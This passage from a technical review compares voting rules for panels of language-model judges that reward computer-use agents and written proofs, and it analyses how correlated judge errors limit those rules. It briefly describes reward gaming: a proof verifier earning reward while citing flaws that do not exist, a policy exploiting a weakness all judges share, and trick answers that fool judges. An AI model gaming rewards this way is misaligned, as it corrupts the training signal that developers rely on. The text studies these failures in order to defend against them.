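Asking the same judge again removed only five of its 22 false positives and lost 16 successes. Adding a different model removed 13 false positives and lost 25 successes, which is a better trade-off. Adding the third judge didn't help under unanimity, because it passed all nine failures that the other two had both accepted, and it rejected three more successes.

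For the panel of three, majority voting had the higher J (0.66 against 0.50) and unanimity the higher precision, as in the earlier example with five independent verifiers. But unanimity protected against false positives much less than it would have if the judges' errors had been independent. Given their individual error rates, three independent judges would all have passed about one of the 133 failures and about 69 of the 139 successes, whereas these three passed nine failures and 79 successes. Correlation multiplied the false positives by almost eight but the accepted successes by only 1.15.

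The Youtu-Agent team prefers unanimity, arguing that more sampling can make up for lost successes but not for unreliable rewards. Its version also requires the judges to agree before calling a run a failure, and gives no verdict when they disagree. Under this rule, 93% of the panel's failure verdicts were correct, compared with 85% under majority voting. In GRPO, a run without a verdict could be dropped from its group, whereas ZeroGUI's rule scores it as a failure and pushes the policy away from it. The team did not test whether its rule improves training.

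### More evidence instead of more votes

Voting cannot correct errors caused by information missing from the screenshots. In one of the Youtu-Agent team's examples, an agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes. It succeeded, but no screenshot showed the new file's size, so the judge could not confirm this. Further calls to the judge would have lacked the same information.

A stronger model does not necessarily solve this either. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) upgraded an existing screenshot judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and tested it on 140 web tasks. Its false-positive rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-negative rate rose from 24% to 44%, similar to the effect of a stricter voting rule.

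Several verifiers from 2026 instead inspect the computer after the agent has finished. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lists the conditions that should hold if the task is complete. It then checks each condition by reading files and settings, running commands, or clicking through the programs, and counts a condition as met only if it finds explicit evidence. A run passes if more than 80% of the conditions hold, which means all of them when there are five or fewer. On 321 desktop runs, GPT-5.5 judged 78.5% correctly from the first and last screenshots alone and 86.9% with this procedure. The median check used about five times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), or about as many as a few more votes would use.

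Giving the judge access to the computer can reduce both false passes and false failures, which a stricter vote cannot do. When Shi and colleagues let GPT-5.5 operate the interface, its precision and recall both rose. The benefit depends on the judge searching competently. Letting the smaller Qwen3.6 model explore the interface freely raised its precision but sharply lowered its recall, because it tended to judge a task failed when it could not find evidence. Giving it the list of conditions and more direct tools fixed the problem.

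Cui and colleagues took majority votes over repeated checks and found that voting improved accuracy most for a verifier that could inspect the computer. They suggest that this verifier had more ways to reach a verdict, so its repeated checks would differ more than repeated readings of the same screenshots.

Better evidence seems to help in training too. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same agent with different sources of reward and measured the share of 280 tasks it solved at least once in four attempts. The ZeroGUI judge, which they ran with a majority vote of four, raised that share by 1.4 points. A judge they had trained to decide when and what to inspect raised it by 3.2 points, but the gap between the two judges is only five tasks. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, an agent trained on the inspecting judge's rewards reached 34.0% on OSWorld, and one trained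 on the benchmark's own scripts reached 34.9%.

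## Grading written proofs by majority or by a single objection

A judge of written proofs has only the text to examine, whereas a judge of computer-use agents can inspect the files and settings an agent leaves behind. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key. Even when there is one, a model can reach it through faulty reasoning, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Programs that check formal proofs are reliable, but the libraries they depend on are far from covering modern research mathematics (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*). A language model is therefore the practical verifier for most written proofs.

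Flaws in proofs are easy to miss. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flawed proof that human graders had given full marks. The theorem concerns perfect powers, which are numbers such as 8 = 2³ and 36 = 6². According to the proof, beyond some point no perfect power lies strictly between one square and the next. For each exponent, the proof works out the range in which the base would have to fall. It then shows that the total length of these ranges shrinks toward zero, and concludes that they eventually contain no whole numbers. But a short range can contain a whole number, as the range from 2.9 to 3.1 does. The claim is also false, since every cube that isn't itself a square lies between two consecutive squares, as 27 lies between 25 and 36.

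The theorem is true and the rest of the proof uses the claim sensibly, so a reader who follows the overall plan has little reason to stop at this step. GPT-5-mini, a fairly small model, stopped there and rejected the proof.

Much stronger models still miss many flaws. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 27% of the flawed proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. In 88% of GPT-5.5's misses, the flaw was a faulty reasoning step or a structural problem such as an incomplete argument.

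### Rejecting a proof on any objection

Huang and colleagues tried three versions of a unanimity rule they call "pessimistic verification," in which a proof passes only if none of several checks finds a flaw. The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof. The vertical version splits the proof into chunks of a few lines and asks the judge to examine each one closely, with the full proof as context. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as a round finds an error. With three rounds, it needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

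The researchers used three datasets. The main one has 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of human-graded solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. Only solutions with full marks counted as correct. The second, Hard2Verify, has 200 human-labeled solutions by strong models to recent competition problems. For the third, the researchers gathered problems from university contests and doctoral exams and had GPT-5 label the solutions, so it is useful only for testing weaker judges.

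On the 300 olympiad solutions, Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with the simple version of their rule, which rejects a solution on any objection. As the number of checks grew, the performance of majority voting barely changed, while that of their rule kept improving. They left majority voting out of their other experiments, so this comparison covers only one dataset. Majority voting also fell short in a small test in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 passed seven of 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and taking a majority of five judgments did not fix this.

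Three rounds of progressive checking raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 on the 300 solutions from 0.780 to 0.849. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of flawed proofs that the verifier rejects. The true-positive rate fell from 0.923 to 0.857, but the implied false-positive rate fell further, from about 32% to 16%. J therefore rose from 0.60 to 0.70, in line with the earlier example of lenient verifiers.

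Even so, many false positives remain. If only 10% of a policy's proofs were correct, then at these rates, 24% of the rewarded proofs would be correct with a single check and 38% with progressive checking.

### Why majority voting misses flaws

Suppose a check finds the flaw in a flawed proof 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time. If five checks err independently, the results are as follows.

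| A proof fails if | Flawed proofs that fail | Sound proofs that fail | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single check objects | 30% | 2% | 0.28 |
| At least 3 of 5 object (majority) | 16% | under 0.01% | 0.16 |
| At least 2 of 5 object | 47% | 0.4% | 0.47 |
| Any of 5 objects (unanimity) | 83% | 9.6% | 0.74 |

In this example, majority voting does worse than a single check, even though the checks' errors are independent. Each check is right less than half the time on flawed proofs, so Condorcet's competence condition fails and the majority usually passes them. A single objection is strong evidence of a flaw, because flawed proofs are fifteen times as likely as sound ones to receive one.

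Under unanimity, J peaks at 0.79 with eight or nine checks and then falls, because further checks find few remaining flaws but keep adding wrong objections.

GPT-5-mini's average results do not fit this example, because a single check rejected about 68% of flawed proofs. If every flawed proof had that same chance of rejection, a majority of five independent checks would reject about 80% of them. The majority curve is probably flat because some flaws are much easier to find than others. For example, if half of the flawed proofs contain an obvious error that a check finds 95% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle one that it finds 30% of the time, a single check rejects 62% of flawed proofs. A majority of five rejects nearly all of those with obvious errors but only 16% of the others, for an average of 58%. Rejecting a proof when any of the five checks objects raises the average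 to 92%.

A judge can be right about most flawed proofs and still fail Condorcet's condition on the hardest ones by being right no more than half the time. These proofs also matter most in training, because a policy can easily learn to avoid obvious errors that always lose it the reward.

### Were the rejected proofs really correct?

The measured drop in GPT-5-mini's true-positive rate is accurate only if the human labels are right. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that had full marks in the dataset but failed progressive checking, and sorted the objections into three kinds.

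| Judge | Proofs reviewed | Baseless objection | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The three stronger judges often found real errors that the human graders had missed. One proof, for instance, listed all five solutions to an equation but never showed that there were no others. But 18 of 20 objections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, were baseless. When the judge is weak, requiring unanimity does reject correct proofs.

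The review is biased toward strict rules, however. The researchers checked only proofs that their method had rejected and the graders had accepted, so correcting a label could only improve the method's score. They did not look for sound proofs that the graders had marked as flawed and the judge had passed. Human labels do contain many errors. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimated accuracy of 90.4% for the human graders of another large set of proofs.

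Strong models can also be too strict. In Kong and colleagues' expert-labeled set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated routine omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as serious errors. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger judges rarely make baseless objections, partly because the studies differ on what counts as an error. Kong and colleagues' experts counted a proof as invalid only if it had a fatal error, not one that a small correction would fix. Huang and colleagues count minor errors separately because they consider the right verdict on them a matter of taste.

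This ambiguity is a bigger problem under unanimity, because when checks interpret an instruction differently, the strictest one can reject the proof by itself. The judges in Huang and colleagues' experiments had instructions to pass proofs with only minor, easily fixable issues, yet GPT-5-mini rejected one proof over what was essentially a typo.

The prompt can also change how strict a judge is under the same voting rule. Mahdavi and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B two different prompts and took a majority of five judgments with each. With a general prompt, the panel passed almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. With a stricter prompt, 58% of the proofs it passed were correct, and it still passed 87% of the correct proofs. The result of comparing voting rules with a single prompt may therefore depend more on that prompt's strictness than on the rules.

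Splitting a proof into parts also creates more chances for a baseless objection. Mahdavi and colleagues had a judge divide proofs into steps, assess each step separately, and pass a proof only if every step passed. Precision rose, but the true-positive rate and overall accuracy fell, so their results favored judging the proof as a whole.

### More checks in grading and search

Kong and colleagues used unanimity to grade proofs by different models. They trained a judge with GRPO on expert-labeled proofs, ran it eight times on each new proof, and accepted a proof only if all eight runs did. The training improved the judge, and the voting rule played no part in it. On 94 held-out proofs, going from one run to eight changed the results as follows:

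| Runs | True-positive rate | Flawed proofs that fail | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Eight, all must pass | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |

Unanimity cut the false-positive rate from 23% to 15% and lowered the true-positive rate by only two points. If the runs' errors had been independent, requiring all eight to agree would have passed only about 19% of correct proofs and almost no flawed ones. The actual changes were much smaller, so the runs must have mostly given the same verdicts, as the four calls to one judge did in ZeroGUI. They still differed enough to catch some additional flaws. The sample is small, though, and the eight-point drop in false positives amounts to only a few proofs.

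Barkallah and colleagues also used unanimity for grading, but changed what the judge reads. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The judge checks every module separately, and another call to the model decides which objections are serious enough to count. The procedure runs k times, and the proof passes only if all k runs accept it.

In one olympiad solution, an early module shows that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative. A later module treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which is a much stronger statement. The judge detected the unjustified step when the two statements were side by side.

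Barkallah and colleagues varied k, the number of runs, from one to eight to measure the trade-off between precision and recall. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge reports, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Each extra run can add reports but never remove any, so recall tends to rise and precision to fall. With GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, the modular method and an ordinary judge both found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

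On harder material, extra runs found much less. The researchers collected 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later disclosed. After eight runs, both methods missed about 40% of those errors. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 attempts at research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. The ordinary judge found 54% of them in one run, and more runs added almost nothing. The modular method found 66% in one run and 71% with more runs. Rewriting the proof presented the argument differently, which helped more than running the judge again on the same text.

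In search, a model writes a proof, receives objections, and revises it until the checks accept it or a limit is reached. Huang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, without any further training, on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per attempt, and 22 with progressive checking, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve-check version. On one problem, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking.

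A unanimity rule in search can also fail for technical reasons. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, built a system to attack an open problem in coding theory and required three model judges to approve any claimed solution. Twelve attempts reached the judges and none passed. In ten of them, one judge had returned an error or an unreadable response, which the system recorded as a rejection. No proof could have passed in those cases, and the system gave no warning. In a GRPO run, the same fault would give every proof in a group a reward of 0 and remove the learning signal.

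The panel still helped in three of the twelve cases, where Gemini 3.1 Pro approved a claimed solution that GPT-5.4 rejected. Xu and colleagues note that any rule requiring more than one approval would have blocked these claims, so the cases support using different models rather than unanimity in particular. The researchers recommend recording a failed check separately from a rejection.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 turned objections into labels

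In these examples, unanimity affects grades or decides when a search stops. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek used a related rule to produce training data. Their system had a verifier that scored proofs and a generator that learned to write them. The verifier gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed proof.

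At first, the verifier's reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the flaw it described didn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the problems named in an analysis existed and justified the score, which they call meta-verification. When they added the second model's rating to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

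As the generator improved, its proofs needed new labels to keep the verifier up to date. The labeling procedure for each proof had these steps:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses, each with a score.
2. Every analysis that reports a problem, and so gives a score of 0 or 0.5, receives m meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
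4. If none of the n analyses found a valid problem, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the program discards the proof or sends it to human experts.

Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, and five analyses give a proof 1, one gives 0.5 and two give 0. Each of the three critical analyses receives five meta-checks. If at least three of the five confirm each analysis that gave 0, the label is 0, even though most of the analyses found no problem. If the meta-checks confirm only one of those two analyses, the proof gets no automatic label. If they reject all three critical analyses, the label is 1.

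This procedure lets a few analyses that find a flaw determine the label, even if most analyses missed it. Majority voting then decides whether a particular objection is right. Shao and colleagues found that models do this more easily than they find problems from scratch. If each meta-check is right more than half the time, Condorcet's argument applies again.

The earlier example shows how much meta-checks can help. Suppose that each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a flaw in a flawed proof and a 2% chance of reporting one in a sound proof, and that each meta-check is right 80% of the time. Assume that errors are independent and, for simplicity, that one confirmed objection is enough to reject a proof. With eight analyses and no meta-checks, rejecting a proof on any objection catches 94% of flawed proofs but also rejects 15% of sound ones. Adding five meta-checks per objection reduces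 the share of sound proofs rejected to about 1%, while still catching 93% of flawed ones.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests a method that first proposes possible errors in a solution and then validates them. The experiments used the open model gpt-oss-120b and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On a set of problems from the Putnam university competition, the method rejected 70.4% of flawed solutions, compared with 38.4% for majority voting over 16 judgments. On Hard2Verify, the figures were 84.7% and 69.2%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the method also beat voting at every matched token budget. Majority voting still improved on a single judge, which could meet the 5% limit on the Putnam set only by passing every solution.

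In the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, the automatic voting procedure replaced human labeling entirely. In quality checks, its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but Shao and colleagues did not compare it with a plain majority or unanimity rule. The labels trained the verifier, whose score for a proof made up 76% of the weight in the generator's reward. The rest rewarded the generator for assessing its own proof accurately. The voting procedure therefore influenced the generator only through the verifier.

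Outside training, the same project used both simpler rules. The researchers measured the generator's accuracy on test problems by taking a majority of 8 or 32 analyses. In their most intensive search, they revised proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Expert graders found that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with this search, and every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks.

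## Nine language-model judges worth about two votes

Repeated runs of one judge mostly agree with each other in both computer use and proof grading, so a natural remedy is a panel of different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families answer the same questions and compared their answers with known labels. The nine judges together provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

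### The judges and the questions

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All date from 2024 or 2025, so they are older than the leading models of late 2026.

Most of the questions tested natural language inference, in which a judge reads short texts and decides how they relate. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of these three datasets. Every item had labels from 100 human annotators, and the most common label counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

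As with a panel of verifiers, the question is how often the other judges are wrong when one of them is. These judges don't pass or fail a policy's outputs, however, and a unanimous verdict here means that all nine gave the same answer.

### Effective votes

Kohli recorded a 1 for every item a judge got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The correlation between two such records is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. On MNLI, the mean over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of votes:

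effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ the mean correlation. The formula compares variances. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)·ρ. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much. For the nine judges,

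9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges with this correlation is worth more than about 2.6 votes. Panels of five averaged 1.96 votes, so the other four judges added only 0.22.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 votes. Using judges from different developers helped little. The correlation between two judges from the same developer was only 0.047 higher than between two from different developers, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers.

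The number of effective votes describes the variance of an average and does not predict how accurate a voting rule will be. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) altered the correct labels in a set of comparisons so that one group of judges was often wrong together. Majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

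### What independent judges would have achieved

To measure how much the correlation reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges. The simulation first tabulates how often each judge gives each answer when a particular label is correct, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators. For every item, it then draws one vote from each of the nine judges' tables and takes the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated judges keep their real error rates and do worse on items that people find hard, but one judge's mistake on an item no longer makes another's more likely.

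| Dataset | Possible answers | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent panel (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 3 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one and no better than its best judge. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

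The judges' accuracy when unanimous matters most for a reward rule that requires all verifiers to agree. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed, so they would have made almost no unanimous mistakes, compared with the real panel's 29.

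The 90.9% is close to what two independent judges would achieve. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. If two independent judges had that accuracy and split their errors evenly between the two wrong labels, both would be right on 46% of items and both would make the same mistake on 5%, so they would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed.

Unanimous answers were still much more reliable than the rest, on which the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. They were also far more common than they would be if the judges were independent. Nine independent judges with 67.5% accuracy would all be right on about 3% of items, but these nine were all right on 29%. As with the panels that judged computer-use agents, correlation makes unanimous answers less reliable but more common, so requiring unanimity discards less.

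### Ambiguous questions, mathematics and code

Language inference may exaggerate the problem, because people often disagree about the right answer. If 55 annotators choose one label and 45 choose another, nine judges that all choose the second label are all marked wrong. Some of the shared errors were of this kind. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those came from the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement.

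Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, which were worth 5.8 votes, implying a correlation of about 0.08. Labels drawn this way can be correlated only because some items are more contentious than others, so 0.08 is a rough estimate of how much correlation ambiguity causes among people. The judges' correlation was almost five times as high.

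The simulation accounts for difficulty more crudely. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI when human disagreement was divided into three levels, and 13.5% when it was divided into ten. With ten levels, it explained up to about a third of the shortfall on another dataset. Some items may also be hard for models but easy for people, and the simulation counts errors on those as correlation. Whether shared errors come from difficulty or correlation makes no difference to a voting rule, because the judges fail together either way.

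Models fail together on mathematics and code too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, had 67 models attempt problems whose answers a program could check. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), and on 7.9% of the programming tasks, every model tested on code failed. These models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, but Iyengar found that judges also tend to accept the same wrong MATH-500 answers.

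In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested pass/fail checking directly by having 16 small open models, of up to 14 billion parameters, mark answers to mathematics, science and general questions as correct or incorrect. The judges could see the reference answer, which leaves less room for ambiguity. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. They then tested majority voting in all ten three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, a gain smaller than the sampling error.

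### When a panel is still worth having

The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because a developer needs correct labels to identify that judge. Kohli chose the best judge on the same items used to score it. With 200 labeled items, the standard error for an accuracy near 70% is about three points, while the two best judges on MNLI were less than two points apart. The ranking may also change during training as the policy's outputs change.

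Without labels, the fairer comparison is with an average judge, which panels usually beat. The MNLI panel beat its average member by 4.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for 15 models answering 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. The majority did better than 11 of the 15 models.

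Correlation still weakened that panel considerably. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and wrong on five. Even if they had all chosen the same wrong option on each of those five, their unanimous answers would have been right 95% of the time, but would have covered only about a third of the questions.

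A panel can also do worse than its average member. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safer or otherwise better of two responses in 300 comparisons from a safety dataset. The judges were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

### Weighting the judges

If some judges are better or more independent than others, weighting their votes might recover part of the loss. Kohli tried several weighting methods. One, known as Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without correct labels, and assumes that the judges' errors are independent. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which does require labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere.

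These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and the simulated panel. Weights chosen to cancel out correlated errors closed 21% on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI they did worse than a plain majority vote.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report better results with a method that models the causes of shared errors. They call these causes confounders: features such as length or style that sway several judges without making an output better. The method works from the judges' scores on many outputs and needs no correct labels:

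1. It estimates which judges' scores rise and fall together.
2. It separates links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. It treats one hidden factor as the true quality of the output and the others as confounders.
4. It estimates each output's quality with the confounders taken into account.

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions with panels of 11 to 20 small open models. One version or the other was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets with two possible answers. The version designed for such data beat majority voting on all six, by 3 to 21 points, while the other did worse than majority voting on three. Part of the 21-point gain came from using graded scores instead of votes, since averaging the scores alone gained 8 points.

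CARE also helped against trick answers, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the trick. CARE accepted none of the answers that used two of the six tricks, but 37% to 50% of those that used the other four.

These results are consistent with Kohli's, because Zhao and colleagues measured improvement over majority voting, and a method can do much better than majority voting and still fall far short of what independent judges would achieve. Kohli did not run CARE on the nine judges but argued that it would face the same limit. Hossain and colleagues tested simpler filters that discount agreement among correlated judges and found that these did no better than a plain majority on eight factuality datasets.

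Gupta and Joshi noted in October 2026 that neither CARE nor the methods Kohli tried had been tested inside reinforcement learning. By default, CARE assumes that the strongest influence shared by the judges is quality. If a policy learns to exploit a weakness that all the judges share, that weakness could become the strongest shared influence, and CARE would reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated outputs to identify which shared influence is quality when the assumption is in doubt.

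The closest test in training is in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions, using graded scores from two judges instead of pass/fail verdicts. When they averaged the grades from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the trained model scored 0.307 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.338 when they used DeepSeek's grades alone. Liu and colleagues then set the advantage to zero for the roughly 5% of outputs on which the judges disagreed most, and the benchmark score rose to 0.347. Zeroing the advantage in these cases is similar to the Youtu-Agent team's proposal to give no verdict when judges disagree.

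Their best result, 0.364, came from also giving more weight to the more confident judge. That run paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the benchmark, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On science questions, the gain over the best single judge was only 0.6 percentage points.

### Choosing judges for a unanimity rule

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. On 400 RewardBench comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their mean correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Adding weaker judges increases independence but can lower accuracy. A mixed panel of 11 judges was worth 3.83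 votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newest models alone.

Budianu and Bejar's formula for two verifiers that must both pass an output can be used to compare the effects of accuracy and independence. If both judges pass 20% of wrong outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, a unanimity rule passes 9.8% of wrong outputs. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while instead lowering each judge's false-positive rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

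*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell but the share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing the right pair mattered much more than choosing different families.

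With three or more judges, pairwise correlations no longer determine how often they all err together. Suppose that each of three judges passes half of all wrong outputs and that every pair is uncorrelated, so the panel has three effective votes. The errors could still fall in either of these ways:

| How the wrong outputs divide | Majority passes | Unanimity passes |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter fool all three judges, and each other quarter fools a different single judge | 25% | 25% |
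| A quarter fool no one, and each other quarter fools a different pair | 75% | 0% |

Unanimity gains nothing over majority voting in the first case and blocks every wrong output in the second. Chen's mathematics results are closer to the first. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of language models predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of problems, but they did so on 5.2%. A developer therefore has to estimate how many wrong outputs a unanimous panel will reward by counting how often all the judges pass an output known to be wrong.

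## Choosing the approval threshold for committees drawn from 28 models

Once a developer knows how often a panel's judges err together, they must decide how many passes to require. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyzed this decision for companies and whole economies, assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) added correlated errors to the theory and tested it on 174,384 verdicts from 28 language models.

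### Two reviewers and a split decision

Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of arranging a pair of fallible reviewers who accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. The hierarchy rejects more good projects, and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. For a panel of verifiers, a hierarchy corresponds to the unanimity rule and a polyarchy to the 1-of-n rule.

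Requiring one pass from two verifiers and requiring both lead to different decisions only when the verifiers disagree, so the better rule depends on whether outputs with split verdicts are worth accepting. Two of the verifiers from the earlier example, which each pass 80% of correct outputs and 25% of wrong ones, split on 32% of correct outputs and 37.5% of wrong ones. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an output are equally bad, requiring both passes is slightly better when half of all outputs are correct, because an output with a split verdict is then slightly more likely to be wrong than correct. When only 10% are correct, requiring both is much better, because wrong outputs with split verdicts outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one.

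In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extend the argument to any k-of-n rule. They summarize the stakes in one ratio, which Li and Hai call κ (kappa):

κ = (share of wrong outputs × cost of a false positive) / (share of correct outputs × cost of a false negative)

Li and Hai then define the loss of a voting rule as

loss = false-negative rate + κ × false-positive rate

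When κ is 1, the loss equals 1 − J, so the rule with the highest J is best. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the verdict only for outputs with exactly k passes. This lowers the loss if κ is greater than the probability that a correct output gets exactly k passes divided by the probability that a wrong output does. As κ rises, this condition holds for higher values of k, so a higher κ favors a stricter rule.

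For the five independent verifiers in the earlier example, this calculation gives the following results.

| Rule with the lowest loss | Range of κ | Share of outputs that are correct, if both errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | below 0.02 | above 98% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 84% to 98% |
| At least 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.19 to 2.3 | 30% to 84% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 2.3 to 28 | 3.5% to 30% |
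| All 5 (unanimity) | above 28 | below 3.5% |

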